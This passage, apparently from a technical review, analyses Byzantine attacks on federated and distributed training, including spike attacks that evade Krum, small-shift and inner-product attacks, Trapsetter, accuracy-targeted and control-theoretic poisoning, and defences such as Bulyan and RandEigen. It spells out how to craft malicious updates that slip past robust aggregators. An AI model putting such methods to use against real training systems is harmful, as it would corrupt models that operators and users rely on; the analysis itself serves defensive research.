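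$$2(\gamma^2+ds^2)\;<\;28\cdot 2ds^2$$

The spike can therefore reach √27·√d·s, or about 1,470s. With 9 attackers among 39 workers, the same calculation gives about 380s.

None of this violates Krum's distance guarantee. The squared error is 27 times the spread of the honest gradients, and Krum's proven bound for 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, allows up to 60 times (κ = 60). The guarantee limits only the total length of the error, so attackers can put all of it into one parameter.

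### What the attack did to two networks

El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the attack on a small MNIST network with about 80,000 parameters and a CIFAR-10 network with about a million. Besides Krum, they used a rule they call GeoMed, which selects the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. The true geometric median is harder to compute and usually matches none of the received vectors, so these results do not show how it would have performed.

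| Data | Byzantine workers | Initial learning rate | Krum | GeoMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, attack in rounds 1–50 only | 27 of 57 | 1 | No recovery by round 1,000 | No recovery by round 1,000 |
| CIFAR-10, attack in every round | 18 of 39 | 0.1 | Accuracy 33% lower at round 1,000 | No useful model |
| MNIST | 9 of 39 | 1 | Ineffective model | Ineffective model |
| MNIST | 9 of 39 | 0.2 | Withstood the attack but learned slowly | Withstood the attack but learned slowly |

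The paper calls each round an epoch, which usually means a full pass through the data. After the attack on MNIST stopped, each update under Krum used one worker's batch of 83 images, so the 950 remaining rounds used about 79,000 images, or 1.3 passes through the training set. That is a short time for a recovery, but an untrained network of this kind normally learns to classify most digits in a single pass, so the attacked models seem to have been worse starting points than untrained ones. The learning rate cannot explain this, because it had only fallen from 1 to 0.91.

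The damage from the attack depended on the learning rate. El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest that a large step in one parameter can move the model into a region that ordinary training rarely reaches, and keep it there. On MNIST, with 9 of 39 workers Byzantine, a learning rate of 0.2 was low enough to prevent this.

A third rule, Brute, finds the n − f gradients that lie closest together and averages them. It kept its accuracy in both main experiments, with 5 of 11 workers Byzantine. But it has to compare every group of n − f gradients, and with 57 workers, 27 of them Byzantine, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ groups. At a billion groups per second, a single round would take more than five months. In additional tests, Brute failed on CIFAR-10 when the learning rate was 0.5. It also failed on MNIST when it measured distance by the largest difference in any one parameter and the attackers shifted all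 parameters together.

### One worker or nearly half of them?

El Mhamdi and colleagues write that a single Byzantine worker can make training with any known robust rule produce a useless model. Their experiments did not test the single-worker case. Byzantine workers made up 47 per cent of the total in the main MNIST experiment, 46 per cent in the one on CIFAR-10, 45 per cent in the one on Brute and 23 per cent in the later tests.

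The geometry partly supports the claim for Krum, since a lone attacker can hide a spike of 283s, about three-quarters the size of the spike that 9 attackers among 39 workers can hide. But "any known rule" is too broad. Under the coordinate-wise median, a spike in one parameter has no more effect than any other extreme value. Brute averages several gradients, which dilutes a spike from a single worker.

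### Had the models converged?

The paper reports only accuracy on test images, not gradients, curvature or training loss, so the experiments do not show whether the damaged models had converged. At least four situations would produce the same low accuracy.

| Where the model might be | Honest gradient | Curvature | Effect of more honest training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far out on a long slope | Clearly above zero | Any | The model returns slowly |
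| Near a saddle point | Close to zero | Negative in some direction | The model eventually leaves |
| Where many units are dead | Zero for those units | Zero for those units | The units stay dead unless other parameters change |
| In a poor minimum | Close to zero | Not negative in any direction | The model stays |

If the attack leaves the model on a long slope of the loss function, it has only stalled training. Suppose it has raised the output bias for one digit by 2,000, so that the network predicts that digit for every image. If all ten digits are equally common, the honest gradient for this bias is about 0.9. At a learning rate near 1, honest training then needs roughly 2,000 rounds to undo the change, more than twice the number in the experiment. El Mhamdi and colleagues do not report how far their attack moved the parameters.

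Dead units are another plausible explanation. Both networks consist largely of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for every training image, small changes to its parameters don't affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and it stops learning.

The convergence theorem also probably did not apply to these runs. For 57 workers with 27 Byzantine, Krum's proof requires the true gradient to be more than about 209 times as long as the typical noise. Gradients from batches of 83 images are unlikely to have met this condition at any point in training. If they had, the attack would have been harmless at that point, because a spike of 1,470s is about 5 times the typical noise and so at most 2.5 per cent of the length of such a gradient.

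The theorem and the experiments are therefore compatible, mainly because the theorem guarantees progress only until the gradient is less than 209 times the noise, and a useless model can easily be in that region. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD*, later called this kind of condition "quite stringent" and proved that no aggregation rule can satisfy it if honest workers add random noise to protect privacy. Yet their networks often reached reasonable accuracy even when a relaxed version of the condition failed, so training can still produce a reasonable model when the theorem doesn't apply.

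### Do large networks have only good minima?

*The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014) provides much of the evidence that the local minima of large networks are about equally good. It compared neural networks with models from statistical physics. In its experiments, small networks often ended in poor minima, but final losses varied less between runs as networks grew.

In *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, Kawaguchi (2016) proved the stronger result that every local minimum of the squared loss is a global minimum in *deep linear networks*, which have several layers but can only compute linear functions. He extended this to nonlinear networks only under a simplifying assumption about how their units behave. Even linear networks, if they have more than three layers, have saddle points without negative curvature. This matters under attack because a server that tests for negative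 curvature could mistake such a point for a minimum.

Other researchers soon found poor minima in nonlinear networks. Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu (2016), in *Local minima in training of neural networks*, constructed datasets that produce them. *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations* (2019) proved that they occur for typical data in a broad class of networks, including ReLU networks. Training normally doesn't reach these minima, and proofs that they exist don't show that it ever does.

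In *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019), Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether an unusual starting point is enough to lead training to poor local minima. They proved that a ReLU network can imitate a linear classifier and inherit its local minima. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 from several starting points and took measurements that El Mhamdi and colleagues had not. In the table, a bias is the constant that a unit adds to its input.

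| Starting point | Loss after training | Length of gradient | Smallest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.0007 |
| Imitation of a linear classifier | 1.570 | 0.041 | 0.0156 |
| Biases raised by 20 | 2.330 | 0.009 | 0.0005 |
| Random biases from −50 to 50 | 2.315 | 0.005 | 0.0000 |

A network that assigns every class a probability of 10 per cent has a loss of 2.303, so the last two networks had learned nothing. Their gradients were still about as small as the well-trained network's, and the measurements detected no negative curvature, so a useless model can pass both tests of convergence.

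Goldblum and colleagues conclude that networks avoid poor minima because researchers have refined starting points and training methods over many years. The evidence that minima are similarly good therefore covers the regions that ordinary training reaches from ordinary starting points. An attacker who controls the early rounds in effect chooses a new starting point, and that evidence doesn't show that the minima near it are good. In the additional MNIST test where Brute failed, the attackers shifted all parameters, including the biases, by the same amount, which resembles the third row of the table.

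Whether the attacked MNIST models ended in a minimum of this kind is unknown, but the learning rate makes a sharp minimum unlikely. Goldblum and colleagues found much higher curvature at poor minima than at good ones. The largest curvature was about 113,600 for the imitation of a linear classifier and 24 for the standard network. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. A flat region or a large number of dead units is a more likely explanation.

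### Recovery after the attack stops

In later experiments with milder attacks, models often recovered. Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, trained networks for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. Five of the 50 workers were malicious and relabelled one class as another, for instance dogs as cats. The server picked five workers per round and used plain averaging. When the attackers took part only in the first 75 rounds, the models recovered quickly and ended up about as good at recognising the targeted class as unattacked models. A few CIFAR-10 runs needed another 50 to 100 rounds. *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning* (2024) likewise reports that honest training repaired a CIFAR-10 model after 120 rounds of poisoning, although the effects of some attacks lasted 30 to 50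 rounds.

These results are compatible with those of El Mhamdi and colleagues, because the attacks were very different. A worker with wrong labels still sends the gradient of a real loss on real images, and most of what the network learns from it is correct. The model's units keep working, and honest gradients can still repair the model. The 2018 attack pushed one parameter as far as the aggregation rule allowed, at a high learning rate, with nearly half of the workers Byzantine.

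Mild corruption can also leave permanent damage. *Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (2021) cites experiments on centralised training in which blurring the images in early epochs lowered final accuracy, however long training continued afterwards. A temporary attack late in training can do lasting damage too, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues found. Tolpegin and colleagues found poisoning most effective in late rounds, when little honest training follows.

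An operator who notices the damage can restart training. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the server has identified the malicious workers, usually after they have corrupted the model. The server can't return to an earlier version because it doesn't know when the attack began. Instead, it removes the malicious workers, starts again from a fresh model and estimates most of the remaining workers' updates from stored records of the first run. In one test on MNIST, this worked as well as complete retraining and saved the workers 88 per cent of the work on average. Restarting limits the harm to a delay, even if the first model is permanently damaged, but only if the operator sees that something is wrong, which a simple accuracy test would have shown for the useless models of 2018.

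### Bulyan

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed *Bulyan* to remove the spikes that distance-based rules let through. It adds a check of each parameter to an existing rule such as Krum:

1. The server applies Krum to all the gradients, moves the one it selects to a separate list, and repeats this with the rest until the list contains n − 2f gradients.
2. For each parameter, it finds the median of the values on the list and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

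With 7 workers, one of them Byzantine, the list contains 5 gradients. If their values for one parameter are 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 283, the median is 1.1. The three values closest to it are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, so the result is 1.1. The attacker's value of 283 has no effect, even though Krum put the attacker's gradient on the list.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3 so that honest values outnumber malicious ones on the list and enough of them remain around the median. It tolerates at most 9 attackers among the 39 workers in the later experiments, and at most 13 among 57. The first experiment had 27 attackers, far more than Bulyan could have tolerated. *SpectralKrum* (2025) notes that small groups of workers may not meet the requirement.

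El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that, within this limit, each parameter of Bulyan's result differs from any honest worker's value by an expected amount of order σ/√d, where σ is the typical length of the noise in a whole gradient. If the noise is equally large in every parameter, σ/√d equals s, so the attackers' influence on a single parameter falls from hundreds of standard deviations to about one.

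The proof gets this bound by dividing the noise evenly among all parameters, but the noise in real networks may be uneven. If 10 of 80,000 parameters carried all the noise, each could be off by about σ/√10, or 89 times σ/√d. Bulyan also lets attackers shift every parameter slightly. An error of s in each of 80,000 parameters has a total length of 283s, the same as the spike that one attacker can hide from Krum. The attack from *A Little Is Enough*, which later defeated Bulyan, uses many such small shifts.

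In the experiments with 9 of 39 workers Byzantine, Bulyan was the only robust rule that the attack did not affect on either dataset, and on MNIST it matched the average of the honest workers. Without attackers, it learned almost as fast as plain averaging once each worker used at least 24 images per batch on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10. When Bulyan is combined with Krum, its computing time grows with n²d, as Krum's does, while that of averaging grows with nd. Guerraoui and colleagues ran it only with 3 Byzantine workers among 15 because it took so much computation, although with 6 it would have needed 27 workers in any case.

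### Can a rule be independent of the number of parameters?

*Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) explains that comparing parameters one at a time cannot remove the factor √d. Attackers who control a fraction ε of the vectors can shift each parameter by an amount proportional to √ε, which adds up to a total shift proportional to √(εd). The same worst-case bound applies to the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median. For ε = 0.1 and d = 80,000, √(εd) is about 89, while the best possible bound, √ε, is about 0.3. Both figures omit constants and are multiples of the honest gradients' standard deviation in the direction where those gradients vary most.

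Known rules that achieve the smaller bound examine combinations of parameters. They find the direction in which the received vectors vary most, remove or downweight outliers along it, and repeat until the variation is small enough. Many small shifts in a common direction then show up as one large shift. But finding this direction exactly takes on the order of d³ operations, which is too many for a large network. Practical versions therefore split the vectors into chunks and process each one separately.

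Choudhary and colleagues attacked these versions by causing nearly the largest possible error in every chunk. If a million parameters are split into chunks of 1,000, there are 1,000 such errors, and their combined length is about 32 times that of one. When the attackers controlled a fifth of the vectors, accuracy in several tests fell from over 80 per cent to below 10, while earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5 per cent.

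Two years later, *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduced RandEigen, a rule that doesn't need chunks. It uses a fast randomised method to estimate the direction of greatest variation, so its running time grows only slightly faster than nd. It stops removing outliers when the variation stops changing much, and can be run without knowing in advance how much honest gradients vary. The proof covers attackers who control less than a twelfth of the vectors, or at most 4 of 57 workers. In experiments, the rule still worked when attackers controlled 20 per cent, and it withstood ten attacks, including the one on chunks. Without attackers, it lowered accuracy by at most 2 per cent.

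The error that κ-robustness allows can also include a factor of √d, although the definition doesn't mention d. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), the usual definitions obscure this dependence because the spread of the honest gradients can grow with the number of parameters. If every parameter varies by s, the spread is ds², and a κ-robust rule may make an error of √(κd)·s. Measuring the honest variation only in the direction where it is largest can reduce the bound by a factor of √d.

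Even an error bound that doesn't depend on d limits only what attackers can do in one round. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that attacks may exist that barely bias any single update but still achieve a malicious goal over the course of training.

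## What happens in experiments: slower progress, lower accuracy or collapse?

Most experiments measure test accuracy, but low accuracy can mean that training was slow, was held at a false minimum or got stuck in a worse genuine one. The messages the attackers send help narrow down the cause. Many later studies use three older attacks as benchmarks.

### Three attacks on the same four workers

In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, the Byzantine workers send updates that fall within the spread of honest values. For each parameter, they estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the honest values, and all send μ + zσ. To find the largest safe z, they calculate how many honest workers must lie farther out for the attackers' value to become the median. With 50 workers, 24 of them Byzantine, a majority is 26, so two honest workers must lie beyond the attackers. Two of 50 is 4 per cent, and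 about 96 per cent of a normal distribution lies below 1.75 standard deviations, so z is 1.75. The shift has the same sign in every round, so small errors can add up.

*Fall of Empires* (2020), by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, introduced the *inner-product attack*. As Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, describe it, each Byzantine worker sends −ε times the honest average ḡ. A server that averages all n updates then gets

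$$R=\frac{n-f-\varepsilon f}{n}\,\bar g$$

This points uphill once ε exceeds (n − f)/f, which is 3.25 when 4 of 17 workers are Byzantine. Against Krum, a much smaller ε can work better. If the noise in an honest update is clearly longer than ḡ, the vector −0.1ḡ lies closer to the honest average than the honest updates do. Krum may then select it, which moves the model a small step uphill. This fails where the true gradient is long compared with the noise, so the attack can keep the model away from a minimum but doesn't steer it to a chosen point.

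In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), Fang, Cao and colleagues work out how the model would change without an attack, then choose updates that move the aggregate as far as possible in the opposite direction. Under the coordinate-wise median, the attackers send a very low value wherever the honest gradient is positive and a very high one wherever it is negative.

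The earlier example of four workers shows how differently these attacks can end. Three workers are honest, with losses that are lowest at 1.8, 2.0 and 2.2. The fourth is Byzantine, and the server uses the median.

| Fourth worker's message | Where training ends |
|---|---|
| Honest average plus 1.5 standard deviations | 1.9, from any start |
| −0.1 times the honest average | 2.0, but the last stretch takes more than twice as long |
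| An extreme value against the direction of learning | 2.1 if the model started above 2, and 1.9 if it started below |

Without noise, the inner-product attack only stalls training. It pushes against the direction of learning, so the model stops slightly short of the optimum, on whichever side it approached from. Of the three attacks, only the constant shift brings the model to the same point wherever it starts. The attacker can move that point to 2.1 by subtracting the 1.5 standard deviations instead of adding them.

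### How much accuracy robust rules lost

Baruch and colleagues tested their attack with 51 workers whose data came from one pool. The attackers saw only their own data. On CIFAR-10, about 20 per cent of the workers were Byzantine and shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. A small convolutional network reached 59.6 per cent accuracy without attackers. With them, it reached about 43 per cent under plain averaging, 33 under the trimmed mean, 29 under Bulyan and 20 under Krum. These accuracies are calculated from the published losses, such as 66 per cent for Krum, which can only be relative to 59.6. Even when only 5 per cent of the workers were Byzantine, accuracy under Krum was about 40 per cent.

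On MNIST, 12 of the 51 workers shifted every parameter by 1.5 standard deviations. Krum again did worst. Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift to 0.36 standard deviations. By the attackers' formula, 12 of 51 workers should shift by at most about 0.6 standard deviations to pass for the median. Larger shifts can still work because high values raise the median even when they lie above it. With 12 such values, the median is the 26th-lowest of the 39 honest values, about 0.4 standard deviations above the honest mean.

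These are peak accuracies, because the server in this experiment keeps the version of the model that did best on the test set. They don't show whether a run later collapsed. Under Krum, the CIFAR-10 model never got far above the 10 per cent expected from random guessing, so the attack almost prevented learning. Under the other rules, the model learned something and then either settled or kept improving very slowly, and peak accuracy doesn't show which.

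To isolate the effect of a constant shift, one variation had all workers add the same number of standard deviations to their updates, which the server then averaged. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 96.1 per cent to 89.0 with a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and to 77.8 with a shift of 1.5. On CIFAR-10, the same shifts reduced accuracy from 59.6 per cent to 28.4 and 17.5. The MNIST model kept most of its accuracy although every update was shifted in the same way, which looks more like a displaced solution than a collapse.

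In *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023) ran the three older attacks and a new one under the same conditions. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent of workers Byzantine and similar data on all workers. Attackers using the small-shift attack knew the statistics of all updates, and those pushing against learning knew the server's rule. The other attackers knew neither. The table shows accuracies in per cent, converted from the published relative losses.

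| Rule | No attack | Small shifts | Inner product | Against learning | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 67 | 42 | 48 | 50 | 30 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 81 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 39 |
| Trimmed mean | 84 | 54 | 64 | 60 | 36 |
| Bulyan | 84 | 44 | 70 | 61 | 35 |
| Centred clipping | 84 | 72 | 74 | – | 56 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 84 | 81 | 82 | – | 76 |

Divide-and-conquer, the most resistant rule, removes outliers along the direction of greatest variation, which it looks for in a random subset of the parameters.

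In the new attack, the Byzantine workers first predict the next global model from the trend of past ones. They then search for the smallest change to that predicted model that makes it misclassify images, and shorten the update until it is no farther from the predicted honest update than their own normally trained updates are. This attack searches for a damaging direction, whereas the older attacks fix a direction in advance and choose only the distance.

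Every accuracy in the table is above 10 per cent, so the attackers degraded the model without stopping it from learning. On MNIST, the three older attacks reduced the median's accuracy by less than 4 per cent. Attacks do less harm on an easy task, partly because the honest workers' gradients soon become similar.

In experiments by Yue and colleagues, where honest workers had different data, centred clipping failed completely on all three tasks against an attack that targets momentum, which the rule uses as its reference point. The Byzantine workers add a vector at right angles to the honest momentum, so a test for reversed updates may miss them. Centred clipping had looked comparatively safe in the other study, so a rule's record against older attacks is weak evidence of how it will do against an attack designed to target it.

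### Trapsetter

Yue and colleagues also designed Trapsetter, an attack that looks for a nearby model with poor accuracy and tries to move the server there. In each round, a Byzantine worker proceeds as follows:

1. It trains on its own data as an honest worker would, which gives it an estimate w̃ of the next global model.
2. It chooses two directions from w̃, one along the line of the honest step and one at random, and lays a grid over the plane they span, out to a radius r.
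3. It measures accuracy at each grid point on its own validation data and takes the worst point as the trap, ŵ.
4. It sends the update that would make an averaging server land on the trap.

If w is the current model and the server subtracts the average update from it, the required update is

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{f}\Big(n(w-\hat w)-(n-f)(w-\tilde w)\Big)$$

Suppose a single parameter is at 3, honest training would take it to 2.9, and the trap is at 3.05. If 12 of 30 workers are Byzantine, each of them sends −0.275 while the 18 honest workers send 0.1. The average is −0.05, and subtracting it moves the parameter to 3.05. Attackers can fully control plain averaging in this way. Against robust rules, they can no longer be sure of landing exactly on the trap, so they vary r and scale their updates to make them less conspicuous.

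The experiments used 30 workers, 100 rounds and three tasks: recognising people's activities from phone sensors, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Honest workers had different data, all of which the attackers could see. The server used a hybrid defence. In one version, it had 100 held-out examples and each round used the aggregation rule that gave the lowest loss on them. In the other, it had no examples and combined the outputs of several rules.

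Against the version with held-out examples, Trapsetter lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points more than other attacks when 30 to 50 per cent of workers were Byzantine. Against both versions, it did more damage on the first two tasks than any other attack the researchers compared. It did less damage on Fashion-MNIST when the server had more held-out examples. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that Trapsetter is particularly suited to this defence, and that the inner-product attack may do more harm under Krum or the trimmed mean.

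Despite the name, the method does not require a trap to be a place the model cannot escape. The attackers look for low accuracy, so the trap may well lie on a slope where honest gradients are large and point straight back out. They also choose a new trap in every round, starting from the current model.

The geometry makes stalling a plausible explanation. In a network with many parameters, a short move in a random direction usually changes accuracy little, so much of the damage probably comes from movement along the line of the honest step. If the worst point on that line lies behind the current model, Trapsetter mainly undoes the round's learning. If it lies ahead, the attackers make the model overshoot. Either would lower the accuracy that Yue and colleagues measured after 100 rounds without leading the model into a worse minimum. Trapsetter is therefore evidence that attackers can lower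 accuracy even when the server checks its results, but not yet evidence that they can choose a bad solution and leave the model there.

### Setting the size of the loss

Zhang and colleagues adapted their attack for attackers who want to make a competitor's product slightly worse without causing a collapse. The attackers choose a target accuracy, such as 10 per cent below normal, and alter the predicted next model until its accuracy on their own validation data falls to that level. They then calculate the update that would make the server adopt this model, using the same algebra as Trapsetter. If they don't know how strongly the server weights their updates, they try larger and larger multiples over successive rounds.

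The table shows the average difference, in per cent, between the actual loss of accuracy and the requested one. The normal accuracies match those of the CIFAR-10 network in the previous comparison.

| Rule | 2.5% requested | 5% requested | 10% requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.36 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Centred clipping | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Bulyan | 0.34 | 0.74 | 1.45 |
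| Coordinate-wise median | 0.50 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| Divide-and-conquer | 0.58 | 1.21 | 3.29 |

Across nine rules and three targets, the attackers came within 1 per cent of the target in 22 of 27 cases. The largest miss was under divide-and-conquer, where even the attack designed for maximum damage lowered accuracy by only about 8 percentage points, so the target of a 10-point loss was probably unachievable.

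The attackers control the model's accuracy, but many different models have the same accuracy, and the attackers don't choose among them in advance. Their target also changes during training. To keep accuracy 10 per cent below normal, they have to cancel the honest participants' gradient repeatedly, so the attack both stalls and steers training, as at a false minimum.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, do give the attackers a fixed destination, a reference model w̃. Their attack, FedSA, comes from control theory, which engineers use to keep machines on course despite disturbances. The attackers measure the gap e between w̃ and the current model and adjust their updates so that

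$$\frac{de}{dt}=-k\,e$$

The gap then shrinks exponentially at a rate k, which the attackers choose. With k = 0.1 per round, 37 per cent of the gap remains after 10 rounds and 1 per cent after 46. A smaller k makes each update less conspicuous. By default, the attackers control 10 per cent of the workers.

Pan and colleagues prove that the model converges to the attackers' target. However, the attackers calculate their updates by dividing by the rate at which the aggregate responds to changes in what they send. This rate is zero if Krum selects an honest vector or if the trimmed mean deletes the attackers' values. The theorem assumes that the response is continuous and, because of the division, that it is never zero. It also sets no limit on how far the attackers can shift the aggregate. In the example with four workers and a median, the attacker would have to cancel a gradient of 1 to hold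 the model at 3, but it can shift the median by only 0.1. The bounds for κ-robust rules therefore still hold, and the theorem describes what attackers can do when the rule responds enough to their updates.

Pan and colleagues suggest using early stopping to obtain w̃, the model the attackers steer towards. They would train normally and halt when accuracy is still 10 per cent below its final level. Such a model lies on the way to a good solution, and honest training can improve it further. If FedSA reaches it, the attackers have chosen where training ends, but in effect they have stalled it at an earlier stage.

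*Beyond Denial-of-Service* (2026) applies this kind of control to *ranking-based federated learning*, in which workers send rankings of the model's parameters instead of numerical updates. Each simulation has 1,000 workers, of whom the server picks 25 per round, and the attack continues for 500 rounds after the model first reaches the target accuracy. The researchers compared it with a cruder attack that interferes whenever accuracy rises above the target and pauses when it falls below. The cruder attack is a clear case of stalling, because honest training improves the model again during each pause and accuracy oscillates around the target.

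### Telling a slow run from a worse solution

Resuming honest training is also the most direct test for the other attacks. The researcher copies the final model, removes the Byzantine workers and continues training by averaging the honest workers' updates. A second run uses only honest workers throughout, with the same starting point and number of rounds, to show how good the model should become. If the attacked model catches up, the attackers only delayed it or held it in place. If it is still behind when the comparison ends, it becomes more likely that the model is in a worse minimum or a flat region.

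A low learning rate can make this test misleading, because a model that is recovering slowly can look stuck. Many training schedules lower the rate over time. On the loss ½(w − 2)², cutting it from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the number of rounds needed to remove 99 per cent of an error from 44 to 459. Raising the rate again speeds up recovery but may also push the model out of a genuine minimum, so testing both settings is safer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues saw lasting damage after a temporary attack, but this result is ambiguous because the learning rate had already fallen to a hundredth of its initial value.

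The researcher can check whether the attackers are still holding the model by comparing the server's aggregate with the gradient averaged over all the honest workers' data. Gradients from small batches are too noisy for this comparison. In the example with four workers, a model held at 1.9 gives an aggregate of zero, while the honest gradient is −0.1. A clear difference like this means that the model would move if the attackers left.

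If both are close to zero, negative curvature in any direction identifies a saddle point. The full matrix of second derivatives is too large to store for most networks, but standard methods can find the most extreme curvatures by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, which takes about as much computation each time as a few gradients. Goldblum and colleagues' useless networks would show no negative curvature, so the researcher also needs the loss on honest data.

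A researcher can test whether the attackers chose the outcome by repeating the attack with a different target and checking whether the final model moves toward it. For a large network, the researcher would compare predictions rather than parameters, since networks with very different parameters can behave alike. If attacked runs with different targets differ from one another no more than honest runs with different random batches do, the attackers have damaged the model without controlling the result.

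All these tests are easy in a simulation, where the researcher knows which workers are honest. An operator doesn't know this and can run them only with trusted data.

### How many workers could an attacker control?

The attackers in these experiments control between 5 and 50 per cent of the workers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that such shares are unrealistic. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent. They would have to buy and modify devices at about $25 each, rent a network of hijacked ones or compromise a popular app. They would then have to avoid detection and keep up with changes in the training software. Anyone who could do this could earn more from stolen passwords or bank fraud.

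One study estimated that, in practice, attackers could compromise at most 0.01 per cent of workers if they manipulate updates directly, and 0.1 per cent if they only tamper with training data. It simulated 1,000 to 34,000 workers, with the server selecting 25 or 50 per round. The attackers knew the aggregation rule but saw only the compromised workers' data. Under robust aggregation rules, including the trimmed mean, no attack within these limits reduced accuracy by more than 1 percentage point on any of three datasets.

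The same was true of *norm bounding*, which only shortens updates above a fixed length before averaging. Even when 1 per cent of workers were compromised, most accuracy losses stayed below 1 point. In one test, the strongest attacks continued for 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of workers compromised. Accuracy kept rising under the trimmed mean, and the attacks reduced accuracy under norm bounding by less than 5 per cent. So small errors did not build up into a collapse within those 5,000 rounds.

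This is consistent with the theory, in which the smallest possible κ is about 0.001 when 0.1 per cent of workers are compromised, compared with 0.33 when 20 per cent are. When only 0.1 per cent are compromised, the server also often picks none of them for a round, and honest training can then repair the model. Zhang and colleagues found that all the attacks they tested became weaker when the server sampled workers at random.

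Plain averaging lost some accuracy under realistic attacks, although Shejwalkar and colleagues report that it, too, converges with high accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent when 0.01 per cent of workers sent manipulated updates. For FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, their paper gives the drop in accuracy from this attack as 10 points in the introduction but about 2 in the results section.

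More importantly, the paper scores each run by the highest accuracy reached in any round. When the server averages updates, the attackers multiply theirs by an enormous number, and the paper notes that learning ends as soon as the server picks one of the attackers. The FEMNIST simulation has 34,000 workers and runs for 500 rounds, with 50 workers picked per round. If three workers are compromised, the server has an 89 per cent chance of picking at least one of them during the run. In most such runs, the model would have learned for a while and then collapsed, so the highest accuracy would come from before the collapse. An operator would lose little by testing every version and keeping the best one, but the last version could be unusable.

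The limits on the attackers' share also depend heavily on the size of the system. At $25 per device, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, not counting engineers' pay, while 20 per cent of a federation of 5,000 phones costs $25,000. Shejwalkar and colleagues count systems with a few thousand workers as realistic but apply the same percentages to them. They also assume that operators can keep out fake accounts, which would make a large share much cheaper. Zhang and colleagues include a later attack by Cao and Gong (2023) that adds fake workers to the system, but consider it effective only against a few simple defences.

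Later attack studies have mostly kept using the larger shares of malicious participants. Zhang and colleagues test 5 to 20 per cent, Pan and colleagues use 10 per cent by default, and Yue and colleagues go up to 50 per cent. Their results are consistent with the finding that tiny shares do little harm, because they concern much stronger attackers. They show what could happen if an attacker gained a larger share, for instance in a small system or one that admits anyone.

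In federations of organisations such as banks or hospitals, up to about 100 members train a model together, and all of them take part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that tampering with the training data had no effect in this setting, even under plain averaging. They did not test manipulated updates there, because they consider it unlikely that anyone would take over the systems of a professionally run company bound by contract. That judgement about security and incentives has to hold for every member. A single compromised hospital among 50 is 2 per cent of the workers, 200 times the limit Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones, and the server includes its update in every round.

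## Can participants corrupt a model whose loss on honest data stays low?

The strongest convergence theorems bound the loss on honest workers' examples. If that loss is strongly convex, a model whose loss is close to the minimum must also have parameters close to the best ones. For example, with a strong convexity constant of μ = 1, an excess loss of 0.005 puts the parameters within 0.1 of the best ones. Low loss constrains a large neural network much less, because many different parameter settings fit the same examples perfectly but give different outputs on other inputs.

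Attackers can steer training in two ways while the loss on honest data stays low. They can lead it to a model that fits the honest workers' examples but does badly on new examples of the same kind, or they can plant a backdoor that affects the model's output only on inputs they chose.

### Why a low training loss may not carry over to new data

A model's *generalisation error* is the difference between its expected loss on new examples and its loss on the training examples. We can bound this error by showing that no single training example affects the model much. A training algorithm is *ε-uniformly stable* if replacing any one honest training example changes the resulting model's expected loss on any input by at most ε. The generalisation error is then also at most ε, because the model's loss on an example depends little on whether that example was in the training data.

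Averaging is stable. If 13 honest workers hold 100 examples each, changing one example changes only one of the 1,300 terms in the average gradient. A robust rule's output can change far more, because a tiny change in one gradient may change which workers' gradients the rule uses.

*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect for SMEA, a rule that averages the set of n − f gradients whose largest variation in any direction is smallest. With one parameter and one misbehaving worker among three, SMEA averages the two closest gradients. In the table, each worker has 100 examples, a real gradient always lies between −1 and 1, and the third worker misbehaves. The second row adapts an example from the paper's proof.

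| Third worker | Gradients | Aggregate | Gradients after one honest example changes | Aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons its data | 0, −1, 0.99 | 0.495 | −0.01, −1, 0.99 | −0.505 |
| Byzantine | 1, −1, 2 | 1.5 | 0.99, −1, −2 | −1.5 |

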